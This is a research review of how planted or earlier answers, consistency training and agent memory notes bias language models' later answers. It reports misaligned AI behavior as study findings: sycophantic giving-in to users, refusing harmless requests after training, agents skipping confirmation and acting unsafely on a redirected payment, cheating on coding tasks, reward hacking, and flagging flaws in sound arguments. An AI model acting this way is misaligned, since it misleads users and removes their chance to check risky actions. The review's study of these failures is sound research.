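A rationale did much less to protect a verdict once a user objected. When the planted verdict matched the model's usual view, adding a rationale reduced the effect of a fairly confident opposing opinion by only 3.1 percentage points on average. The reduction was more than 5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 became easier to sway. In the models tested with it, filler text of the same length that claimed careful thought but gave no argument provided much of the same protection. Models thus hold to a planted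 answer partly because it looks like the product of deliberation.

### Planted calculations, right and wrong

Experiments with moral questions can show that a planted answer changed a model's answer, but not that it made the answer wrong. If GPT-4o changes its answer to a dilemma from 2 to 6 because of a line about its past, it has done so for a bad reason, but 6 may be as defensible as 2. Wang and Koch used 17 factual questions in a separate study of persuasive arguments, but they did not vary who supposedly held the position in that study.

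Huang and Zhang's arithmetic task with the two counters does have an answer key. On 21 versions of the problem, they replaced Sonnet 4.6's answer with text built from the program's true steps. A user then stated the opposite opinion, said "I don't think your answer is right," or asked "Are you sure?" These objections raised the rate at which Sonnet gave up the correct answer by 4 to 6 percentage points when the planted text contained the full calculation, and by 17 to 32 points when it contained only the final value and the verdict.

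Sonnet was also less likely to correct a wrong answer when it saw a faulty calculation leading to it. On 19 of the problems, the researchers altered one step and carried the mistake through to a wrong value and a wrong verdict. Without any objection, Sonnet reversed the wrong answer in 11.3% of replies when it saw only the value and verdict, and in 0.3% when it saw the faulty calculation. Objections also increased corrections by less when Sonnet saw the calculation than when it saw only the wrong value. The increase was 29 points smaller when the user disputed the answer and 41 points smaller when the user asked "Are you sure?"

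Sonnet's replies still depended partly on whether the calculation was correct. In response to those two objections, it corrected the faulty calculation in 57% and 38% of replies and abandoned the true one in 6% and 4%. In 39% of a sample of replies to the faulty calculation, Sonnet named the altered step or the true value at that step, and it corrected the answer in every one of those replies.

Sonnet's replies suggest why a planted calculation has this effect. With the full calculation in its context, Sonnet typically checked a few rounds against it and kept the answer. Such a spot check will usually miss a single altered step. With only the value and verdict, Sonnet started again from the beginning, and in most cases where it changed its answer, it had stopped the new calculation partway. Filler text that only claimed the work had been checked gave about a third of the true calculation's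 protection against the opposing opinion and about three quarters of it against the user who disputed the answer.

These results depend on the model and the problem. On six new programs, the faulty calculation again made Sonnet more likely to keep the answer it supported, but the benefit of the true calculation was too uncertain to confirm. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Haiku 4.5 gave up a faulty calculation more readily than a bare wrong value.

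Written work also helps explain why Sonnet tends to correct itself and Haiku tends to give in when a user challenges answers the two models really gave. Without an objection, 15% of Sonnet's replies contained written numerical work. Under four of six politely worded objections, between 70% and 91% did, and at least 84% of those replies ended with the right answer. When a user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, 98% of Haiku's replies without written work switched to that answer.

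Huang and Zhang placed all the planted calculations in the model's own turn, so their experiment can't show whether the same text would have had less influence if it had been attributed to someone else. They cite Ken Tsui (2026), who found that models correct too few of the errors presented to them as their own.

### The essays on Vladimir Putin

The best-known claim that a language model changes its views to match its own behavior comes from *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), which adapted a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. People who write an essay against their own opinion often move toward the position they argued for. They move more if they believe they chose to write it, and little or not at all if someone ordered them to.

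In the larger of two studies, GPT-4o wrote 900 essays, some in favor of Putin, some against him, and some on an unrelated subject, the normal distribution. In one version of the prompt, the researchers demanded a particular essay. In the other, they told GPT-4o that it could freely choose to write a positive or negative essay, but that they already had more of one kind and would find the other more useful. They then announced an unrelated task, asked for GPT-4o's "true perceptions" of Putin, and had it rate him on four questions. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean, as reported in the January 2025 preprint.

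| Essay | Demanded | Apparently chosen |
|---|---|---|
| In favor of Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Unrelated subject | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

The gap between the favorable and unfavorable conditions was 1.76 standard deviations without a choice and 2.32 with one, so about three quarters of the larger gap was present when GPT-4o had only followed an order. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may be a "context window effect", in which positive text makes later text more positive. They base their case for a functional counterpart to the human sense of self on the increase with apparent choice. Differences in the essays' quality or positivity toward Putin don't seem to explain that increase, because adjusting for Claude 3.5's ratings of both left the effect of choice almost unchanged.

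Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the smaller of the two studies three times. In some trials GPT-4o wrote the essay, and in others the user's message included it. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay in both cases, so the basic shift is not evidence of an effort by GPT-4o to be consistent with its own behavior.

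The three repeats did not vary apparent choice, however, so they do not test the main claim of *Kernels of Selfhood*. Cummins and colleagues argue that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can alter a model's output dramatically, and that there is no evidence that the wording about choice is different. This objection is reasonable, because the two prompts differed in more than the freedom they offered. Researchers could test it by adding the same wording to trials in which someone else wrote the essay. If the shift grew just as much, a sense of self would not be needed to explain the increase.

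Cummins and colleagues also claim, too broadly, that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish text it generated from text the user provided. In Wang and Koch's experiment, GPT-4o adopted the same position about twice as often when the prompt attributed it to GPT-4o as when the prompt attributed it to the user. Kumaran and colleagues found that the pull of an earlier answer disappeared when they attributed the answer to another model. A one-sided essay may influence a model through its content, whoever wrote it, while a number on a scale has little influence apart from whom it is attributed to.

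In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as a person. They point out that they claimed only that it mimics human cognitive dissonance, and they present new data that they say invalidate the evidence in Cummins et al.'s letter.

### Imitation of people or a more general tendency

A language model may reproduce a famous psychology result because its training data describes the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports such a case with Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of lines. When the prompt did not name the experiment and gave the models no character to play, they ignored the group and answered correctly. When the prompt named the experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B began to conform, sometimes stating the correct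 answer and then overriding it in the same reply, while two Llama models behaved as before.

Lehr and colleagues took their wording about choice from experiments on people, so GPT-4o may have been reproducing a familiar pattern, although they don't mention telling the model the experiment's name. They think the effects most likely reflect "a kind of emergent mimicry of human characteristics." But if GPT-4o was imitating the people in dissonance experiments, it did so poorly, because its ratings shifted strongly even when it was given no choice, which is unusual in people, and the effects were far larger than human ones.

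The arithmetic results are less likely to come from imitating a known experiment, because a program with two counters resembles no famous study. When Huang and Zhang planted only a correct verdict, Sonnet reversed it in 13.3% of replies without any objection. When they added the final value, with no calculation to support it, the rate fell to 2.4%. The tendency to stay consistent could still come from human writing more broadly, since people's later sentences usually agree with their earlier ones and a model learns to continue text in the same way. If so, it may also appear on subjects that no psychologist has studied.

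The smaller effects in many newer models suggest that later training can weaken the tendency. Wang and Koch note that this fits developers' efforts to reduce sycophancy, but they did not compare versions of one model with and without training against sycophancy. They propose that comparison as the next test and predict that such training would make a model less likely to adopt a position just because the prompt attributes it to the model.

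## How an earlier answer acts on later ones inside the model

After a language model writes "No", it predicts every later token (a word or part of a word) from a context that includes that "No". Experiments with planted answers show how this affects a model's next answer. Other researchers have studied the effect within a single reply, over long tasks, and in the model's activations.

### Mistakes that grow within one reply

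Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The models began over 95% of their replies with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. ChatGPT was right 40% of the time on average and GPT-4 only 17%.

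When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly answered no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is 9685. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. The researchers checked the false claims in all three sets this way. ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own claims as false, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. They call these claims snowballed hallucinations, because the model makes them to support an earlier mistake but can recognize them as false when asked about them separately.

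This happens partly because the model gives its answer before its explanation. Language models of this type do limited computation per token, and theoretical results suggest that it is too little to determine whether a large number is prime. The opening "No" is therefore little better than a guess, but the model then has to write an explanation that follows it.

The percentages may overstate the effect somewhat. The right answer to a check on a false claim was normally "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" would have done well. But on the senator and flight questions, the models' original mistake was to answer "yes", so this tendency can't be the whole explanation.

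Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question moved the answer to the end of the reply. Errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10% on the prime questions and 30% on the flight questions. When GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning nearly always contained snowballed claims. ChatGPT showed the same pattern. In one reply, it said that three flights left a city that had only two, and then listed a third flight that did not exist.

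Reasoning models mostly avoid the opening guess, but an early slip in the reasoning can still affect the steps after it.

### Past errors in a long task

A model can also continue a pattern of being wrong without repeating any particular claim. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers scored each addition separately, so one mistake did not automatically make the next answer wrong. If the model had wrongly reached 40 and the next number was 7, 47 counted as right whatever the true total was.

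The models' accuracy still fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they too became less accurate when it contained errors.

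How much this matters depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models could keep a simpler record, a counter that goes up by one at each step, in conditions where they failed to keep the running total.

When a model answers a multiple-choice question incorrectly, it usually repeats a wrong answer already in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on graduate-level science questions after wrong answers had appeared in the conversation, either as the model's own or as the user's. When the models then chose a wrong option, it was one of those earlier answers more than 75% of the time. The experimenters had picked the earlier wrong answers at random, so many were not mistakes the models were likely to make by themselves.

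Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode turned on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing a task, may weaken its tendency to continue the text. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers.

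This result comes from a task whose prompt contains everything the model needs to recalculate the answer. A question of fact or opinion may not give the model anything similar to recalculate. For models without a reasoning mode, removing the earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning, but telling the models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

### One changed word in 22 models

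*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) is the most detailed study of what happens inside the model. It covers 22 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and inspect, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions for each of 120 subjects, including chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians. Each conversation contained two different questions about one subject. Counting the two orders separately, this gives 30 pairs per subject and 3,600 in all.

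Armstrong wrote the first answer into the model's turn, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and measured the model's answer to the second question. The two conversations were otherwise identical, so any difference in the second answer had to come from that one token. Armstrong calls this difference the coupling and measures it in log-odds:

$$\ell=\log\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})},\qquad \kappa=\ell(q_2\mid\text{Yes to }q_1)-\ell(q_2\mid\text{No to }q_1)$$

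Suppose a model is asked "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess physically demanding?" If it says yes to the second question with probability 0.60 after answering "Yes" to the first and 0.25 after answering "No", the log-odds are 0.41 and −1.10, and the coupling is their difference, 1.51. If the second question is instead "Is chess mainly a hobby?" and the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.70, the coupling is −1.25. (These probabilities are invented.) A positive coupling means the first answer makes the same answer more likely the second time, and a negative coupling means it makes the opposite answer more likely.

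In 21 of the models, changing the first answer shifted the probability of a second "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. The share of pairs with positive coupling, where a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely, ranged from 12% to 93% in these models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the shift was 71 points and coupling was positive for every pair, so this model was largely repeating the previous word. Coupling therefore measures any influence of the first answer, and only some of that influence is pressure to agree.

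Some of the first answer's influence on later ones may be justified. In the main version of the experiment, the model had to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey, so its first answer gives information about which adult it is playing. This objection is weaker when the prompt describes the model as a helpful assistant. Armstrong ran that version on six models and found similar internal results.

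### The commitment direction

A model keeps a list of activations for each token, called the token's state, and updates it layer by layer. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Armstrong took the state at the first answer when it was "Yes" and subtracted the state when it was "No":

$$d_q=h(\text{Yes};q)-h(\text{No};q)$$

The result is the commitment direction for question q. It depends only on the first question and its answer, because the second question has not yet appeared. When two questions had similar directions, their coupling tended to be more positive. Across models, this correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 on subjects that Armstrong had not used to choose which layer to examine. It generally rose with model size. It also remained after adjusting for how similar the questions were, so similar wording does not fully explain it.

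Armstrong then averaged these directions into one shared direction u and removed it from the model's states:

$$h'=h-\big((h\cdot u)-m\big)u$$

This replaces the state's component along u with m, the component's average value in ordinary text. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. Removing a random direction instead left at least 75% of it.

It is unsurprising that this edit works, because the direction separates having written "Yes" from having written "No", and without it later layers have much less information about which answer the model gave earlier. It is more surprising that one direction works for such different topics. In a separate test, a direction averaged over the other three topics carried nearly all the influence that an edit at a single layer could produce, and the part specific to a question carried at most 16% of the coupling.

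The effect of this information on later answers varies much more. Within most models, whether the coupling was positive or negative depended mainly on how the direction affected the answer to the second question, and hardly at all on how strongly the first answer was encoded along it. Ten attention heads accounted for the whole effect in the smallest models, but the top ten accounted for only 28% to 40% of it in models with 70 billion parameters or more. With only the standing instructions changed, one version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters had positive coupling on 12% of pairs as a survey respondent and 81% as an assistant.

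When Armstrong removed the direction everywhere, Gemma 2 27B became far worse at predicting ordinary text and lost 23 percentage points on a general knowledge exam. Most of this damage came from removing it at the first token of the text, which many models use as a kind of fixed reference point. When that token was left alone, 18 of the 19 instruction-trained models became at most 1.3% worse on a standard measure of text prediction. But two Qwen3 models still reversed more than a third of their answers to questions asked on their own, so the direction evidently also helps these models decide between yes and no.

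Armstrong doesn't recommend using the edit in deployed systems without further testing, and didn't test it on tasks where a model needs to stay consistent. An assistant that has to remember whether it approved a request would need the information that the edit removes. The experiment also can't show whether true and false earlier answers have different effects. Armstrong inserted both answers to every question, and many of the questions are matters of judgment. Armstrong also turned off reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models that have it.

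### Answers that settle before they appear

A model's preference for an answer can become stable before it writes the answer down. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose coupling had changed with its instructions. They asked it to write several lines and end with a verdict, which in the main task was whether the sum of four numbers is even. At each token before the verdict, they used the model's probabilities to calculate how strongly it favored "yes" over "no". They counted it as committed from the point where it gave its eventual answer a probability of at least 0.88 and never switched afterwards.

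On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the answer became visible, though the lead was shorter with a stricter format. On a second task, comparing two sums, the model was right only 84% of the time. It had committed early to eight of its wrong answers, typically about 19 tokens before they appeared. The signal therefore tracks the model's upcoming answer, whether or not that answer is true.

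A model may commit to an answer early because it has already finished the calculation, so early commitment is not necessarily a fault. But putting the verdict at the end of a reply doesn't guarantee that all the reasoning before it helped decide it. Reasoning written after the preference has settled may agree with the verdict without independently checking it. The study doesn't establish that this reasoning is misleading, and its attempts to change the answer by editing the model's internal state did not work reliably.

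### Where the pull comes from

Zhang and colleagues, who described snowballing, think it happens because training teaches models to continue a text in a way that fits what came before. Self-conditioning suggests that models also match the quality of the earlier text, so a record full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, could also be responsible. Armstrong compared three base models, which lack this training, with their tuned versions.

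| Model | Pairs with positive coupling (base / tuned) | Average change in probability of "Yes" (base / tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63% / 44% | 9 / 9 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 74% / 52% | 7 / 17 points |
| Mistral 7B | 93% / 48% | 15 / 9 points |

All three base models showed the effect, so instruction tuning is not needed to produce it. The tuned versions repeated the first answer less often, but the average size of the effect rose in one model, fell in another and stayed the same in the third. Tuning seems to change the direction of an earlier answer's influence, but three comparisons are too few to show whether it usually makes that influence stronger or weaker.

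### Training that rewards consistency

Developers can also train for consistency directly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, taught models to give the same response whether or not a prompt contained an irrelevant cue. A cue might be a user's remark that they like a particular wrong answer. In one of their two methods, the model first answers the clean question, and training then makes that answer y more likely when the cue is present:

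$$L=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{with cue}}),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here π_θ₀ is the model before training and π_θ is the model in training. The other method makes the model's internal states similar in the two cases. Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally. On one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the first method also cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, from 67.8% to 2.9%. However, the model also refused harmless requests more often.

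This kind of training rewards agreement between prompts, which is different from agreement with earlier turns. A later paper, *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), lists a use closer to agreement with earlier turns, which is keeping a model from drifting from its assigned persona. The method could reduce consistency pressure if the cue were the model's own earlier answer and the target were a fresh one, but Irpan and colleagues did not try this. That version might also teach a model to ignore notes it should rely on, and they warn that their training could make models disregard too much information.

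The method doesn't use an answer key, so wrong answers to the clean question can also become training targets. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model behaves well on clean prompts and could otherwise make it consistently unsafe. For the jailbreak training, they used only requests that the model had refused when they were stated plainly.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models that they had deliberately given faults. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, but it made sycophancy worse. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs. They propose that consistency training removes faults that vary from one prompt to another and strengthens those that are stable.

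Africa and Mani proved a more exact condition for methods that draw several responses and train on the highest-scoring one. Selection makes a fault more common if higher-scoring responses are more likely to have it, and drawing more responses strengthens the effect. In their experiments, though, selection was not the main cause of most changes. Training a model on its own outputs without selection explained much of the reduction in unstable faults.

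Rewarding a model for consistency also makes its consistency weaker evidence of truth. Suppose a model's first answers are right 70% of the time, and that in a new conversation it repeats 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Agreement between the two answers then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 and raises the probability that an answer is right from 70% to 81%. Now suppose training removes nine out of ten inconsistencies without changing the first answers. The model then repeats 99% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. The ratio falls to 1.04, and agreement raises the probability only to 71%.

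A changed answer would still be a useful warning, because it lowers the probability that the first answer was right to 0.32 both before and after training. But after training, answers change in about 2% of pairs instead of 22%. Slightly higher exam scores for two of Irpan and colleagues' Gemma models suggest that consistency training can also make answers more accurate.

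## Errors that persist in agents with long-term memory

If an agent saves a wrong answer in persistent memory, it can read the answer again weeks later, often without the text that led to it. The agent then acts on its own note and records the results in the next note.

### How a guess becomes a fact

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this loop with an agent that calls an online service, API X, and repeatedly gets no reply. The service may be broken, or it may be limiting requests for a few minutes. The agent writes "API X failed" in its memory. In later sessions it reads the note and avoids the service, so it never sees evidence that could correct the note. It may also turn the note into a general lesson, "avoid API X," which no longer mentions the missing replies.

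An ideal agent would keep a probability b(h) for each explanation h of what it has seen. Many memory designs keep only the most probable explanation:

$$\hat{h}=\arg\max_h b(h)$$

The agent words its note the same way whether its evidence makes it 60% or 99% likely that the service is broken, so its doubt is lost as soon as it writes the first note. The agent can't recover that doubt by rereading the note, nor can it recover the source if it never saved the error messages or cut them later when it shortened its notes to save space.

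Liao and colleagues call the result a self-reinforcing error. Avoiding the service gives the agent no new evidence that the service is broken, so the probability should stay at 60%. But each session in which the agent works around the service can add another record that fits the note.

### A wrong answer without its source

*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tests whether models can recover from an earlier error when someone points it out. One problem asks for the total price of seven notebooks at 4 dollars and nine pens at 2 dollars. The opening message contains a false remark that the pens come to 27 dollars, which leads to a total of 55 dollars instead of 46. Up to eight further turns use the wrong figure without recalculating it. The model then receives either a generic correction saying that something above is wrong or a directed one saying that the subtotal for the pens is wrong, but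 neither correction gives the right number.

| Turns using the wrong figure | Recovery after generic correction | Recovery after directed correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 79% |
| 2 | 21% | 79% |
| 4 | 58% | 71% |
| 8 | 4% | 50% |

Each percentage comes from 24 attempts by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Recovery after the generic correction fell from 42% to 4%, but it rose to 58% in between, so the results are noisy. The prices stayed in the context throughout, so the model still had the information it needed. Placing unrelated text between the error and the generic correction raised recovery from 17% to 50%. Pressure to stay consistent would produce this pattern, but the follow-up turns also kept using the wrong number, so deference to the user may explain part of it.

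Kwon then gave the correction in a new session that received only a short note about the first one. When the note kept the wrong total and dropped the prices, neither Llama nor the much stronger Grok 4.3 ever recovered the right total. When the note kept the prices and dropped the total, they recovered it in 99% to 100% of attempts. Adding irrelevant text to the note without prices, so that it was at least as long as the other, didn't help. Kwon acknowledges that the task makes this failure inevitable, because no model can recompute a total without the prices.

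With an empty note, Llama and Grok declined to answer every time. With the note that kept the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of attempts and Grok in 57%, and all of Grok's wrong answers repeated the total in the note. Kwon concludes that a lossy memory, one that keeps a conclusion without the work behind it, can be worse than no memory. Of eight models tested, four gave more wrong answers with the lossy note than with the empty one. The other four, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to answer with either note.

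The models' caution depended on whether they could decline to answer. In another version, the software accepted only a number, as many programs that agents use do. All six models in this test repeated the inherited total, in 49% to 100% of attempts. When the note was empty, they never gave that total, although they often made up another number.

A model's stated doubt can also get lost when other software uses its answer. In a test based on real booking dialogues, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong time from its memory in 49% of cases, each time with a caveat such as "19:15 (unverified)". Software that extracts only the time will pass on the wrong time without the caveat.

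The correction had told the models that the figure was wrong, so deferring to a lost source can't justify repeating it. The comparison between lossy and empty notes doesn't show whether the models trusted the note because it was their own. The effect may also be weaker for errors that a model makes on its own. In ten cases where Llama had miscalculated without any false remark, it declined to answer every time.

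The comparison also covers only notes that are wrong. Suppose that 84% of an agent's unsourced notes are right, as in the earlier example of mixed notes, and that an empty memory would leave it with no answer. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right one does good, keeping the notes is worthwhile as long as

$$0.84>0.16\,k$$

or k is below about 5. For a museum label that may well hold, but for a drug dose it probably doesn't.

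Kwon also had models keep a running total of purchases by reading and rewriting their notes over several steps. After a single planted error at the first step, Llama got an average of 7.3 of 8 totals wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 7.0 wrong. Without the planted error, neither got any wrong. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, each addition counted separately, but here each total builds on the previous one, so one wrong total makes the next one wrong too. The result shows how far one error can spread through a memory, but not that the models became worse at adding.

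### What repeated rewriting does to notes

Some agents regularly rewrite their records into general lessons, a process called consolidation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested consolidation on ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few examples. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles in one set without memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles.

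GPT-5.4 continued to solve every puzzle when it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, so bad evidence can't explain the decline. In ten runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of consolidation.

Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could access or change when it updated its notes, to find out which part of the process caused the damage.

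| Method of updating | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes, without editing them | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keeps raw records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

The paper calls rewriting notes in place the most damaging step. But banning it raised accuracy by only 6.8 percentage points. Also hiding the earlier notes from the model as it wrote new ones added another 20 points. This resembles Kumaran and colleagues' comparison of visible and hidden answers, and suggests that earlier lessons distort later ones. The distortion may not be a pull toward agreement, however. A model shown its old notes might also leave out useful details that the notes already appear to cover. Accuracy here is the share of puzzles solved, so the figures don't show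 how many of the notes were false.

Following individual claims through successive versions of a memory would answer that question. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, propose a measure of this kind. They study agents that replace their whole summary at every step:

$$p_t=f_\theta(g,\,p_{t-1},\,a_{t-1},\,o_t)$$

The new summary p_t depends on the task g, the previous summary, the last action and the latest observation. Choi and colleagues define self-consistency bias as the persistence of false claims from the previous summary. If a summary wrongly records that the agent has filled a kettle, the next summary might repeat the claim, correct it or leave it out. A corrected claim might also return later.

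In one run of an untreated agent, false claims persisted even after the agent made observations that should have corrected them. A single run can't show how often this happens. Choi and colleagues also point out that a low count of surviving errors isn't enough to show that a memory is good, because an agent that discarded its whole history would lose its true claims along with the false ones. They compared four additional training goals and found that agents performed best on tasks when their memory was trained to predict rewards, though this doesn't establish that the agents' summaries became more accurate.

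### Lessons written from chance outcomes

A false lesson can also come from an accurate record. An agent that makes a good decision and fails through bad luck may conclude that the decision was bad. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether such a lesson changes what a model does next.

Each of 256 invented scenarios involved a routine task and two tools. A run log showed that the better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent used one of the tools and got an assigned outcome, either a success or a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using the instructions of an existing memory system called ReasoningBank. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run after seeing the log, the previous outcome and one saved note. The note was either the lesson or something else, such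 as an irrelevant fact.

After a chance failure of the better tool, models that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. With an irrelevant note the rate was 0.4%, and it was also 0.4% with a lesson written from a success. Let Y be the share of choices that went to the worse tool, with f for a previous failure and s for a previous success. The main result is

$$(Y_{f,\text{lesson}}-Y_{s,\text{lesson}})-(Y_{f,\text{irrelevant}}-Y_{s,\text{irrelevant}})=0.112$$

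with a 95% interval from 0.097 to 0.126. The subtraction removes the effect of knowing about the failure, which every reader did, and leaves the effect of the lesson.

Chance therefore carried over through the note, even though the log already contained every observation in it. A reader that gives the note extra weight counts one failure twice. In half the scenarios, the log stated that failures were independent one-off events, so choosing the worse tool was clearly a mistake. The effect was 0.042 in those scenarios and 0.181 in the others, where a reader could reasonably suspect that the better tool was still broken.

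The effect also depended on the model. Six of the eleven models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, met Nakayashiki's criterion for carrying over chance results. For the other five, all Claude or GPT models, the data ruled out an effect as large as 0.10. Lucky successes with the worse tool had almost no effect (0.002).

Changing the instructions for writing lessons reduced the problem. Telling the model to judge the decision only by what the agent had known beforehand lowered the rate of choosing the worse tool after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. The rate fell to 3.1% when the model received the same instruction for successes and failures and was allowed to write that nothing needed to change. Neither version met the study's registered standard for every affected model. The scenarios never included a failure that signaled a real change in a tool, so the study can't show whether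 the new instructions would cause a model to miss such a change.

### False, outdated and overextended notes

An agent may rely on a note that was never true, one that is no longer true, or one that is true only in a narrower setting. The curator's assistant could make all three mistakes.

| Failure | Note in memory | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | "The Suez Canal opened in 1867" | The note was wrong from the start |
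| Outdated belief | "The museum closes on Mondays" | The museum has since changed its hours |
| Overextended note | "Keep texts under 80 words" | The assistant applies a rule for wall texts to a catalogue essay |

Checking the notes against an archive would expose the first mistake. Exposing the second requires newer information, and exposing the third requires a record of the curator's original request.

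*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice outdated beliefs when nobody points them out. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, says they have broken a leg. The second message doesn't refer to cycling, but it means the assistant should no longer plan a commute by bike. The test contains 400 such conflicts, placed in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens, with three questions about each. The first asks directly whether the old belief still holds. The second wrongly assumes that it does, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third asks for help, such as a plan for this week's commute, without mentioning either fact.

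The best model got 55.2% of the answers right. Models often found the newer information in the history but did not act on it. Not all of these errors come from memory, because a model that accepts the false assumption in the second question may be deferring to the user. The tested models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the newest.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) examines overextended notes in six frontier models, five of them from the Claude family, using only memories from legitimate requests. In one experiment, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the user told it to stop asking for confirmation. The agent wrote a note about this. In a new session, it faced a high-stakes task, such as changing where a large payment goes, in which asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem.

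Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took the unsafe action less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

If sc(H) is the set of situations to which the original request applied, and sc(m) the set that the note covers, then an agent has written an overbroad note when

$$sc(m)\setminus sc(H)\neq\varnothing$$

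A model judge rated 93% of the agents' 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. For example, "No need to check with me" during a clean-up became a rule never to ask for confirmation. The agents also overgeneralized when they read. Given the full transcript of the task instead of a note, the two models still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of cases, although the transcript showed exactly what the user had allowed. The judge's breadth ratings did not reliably predict how much harm a note did, so reading an agent's notes is not enough to find the dangerous ones.

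Some notes made later judgments less accurate. After a user asked for kindness following a painful event, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29.3% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22.0%. After a user complained that uncritical feedback had harmed them, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. In the coding experiments, agents wrote notes while correctly updating outdated software tests. With those notes, Opus 4.8 cheated 74% of the time on a set of impossible coding tasks, up from 29%, but Fable 5 was hardly affected.

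An agent that treats an earlier permission or preference as if it applied everywhere is consistent with its past, and its note may describe the earlier session accurately. A test that checks only whether notes are true would miss this error.

### Drift as context accumulates

Long-term memory can also change a model's views. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) describes a 2025 finding by Geng and colleagues that accumulating context systematically shifts model behavior. After long conversations, models such as GPT-4 and Claude expressed measurably different positions.

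An assistant's view can persist from one session to the next and still drift over time. Suppose an assistant rates a policy 3.0 on a seven-point scale, then moves 0.1 points in the same direction each new session, influenced by the growing record. Each rating almost matches the previous one, but after 20 sessions the assistant has moved two points. Comparing only neighboring sessions would make it look highly consistent. An answer given without access to the record would reveal the change, because it would still be close to 3.0.

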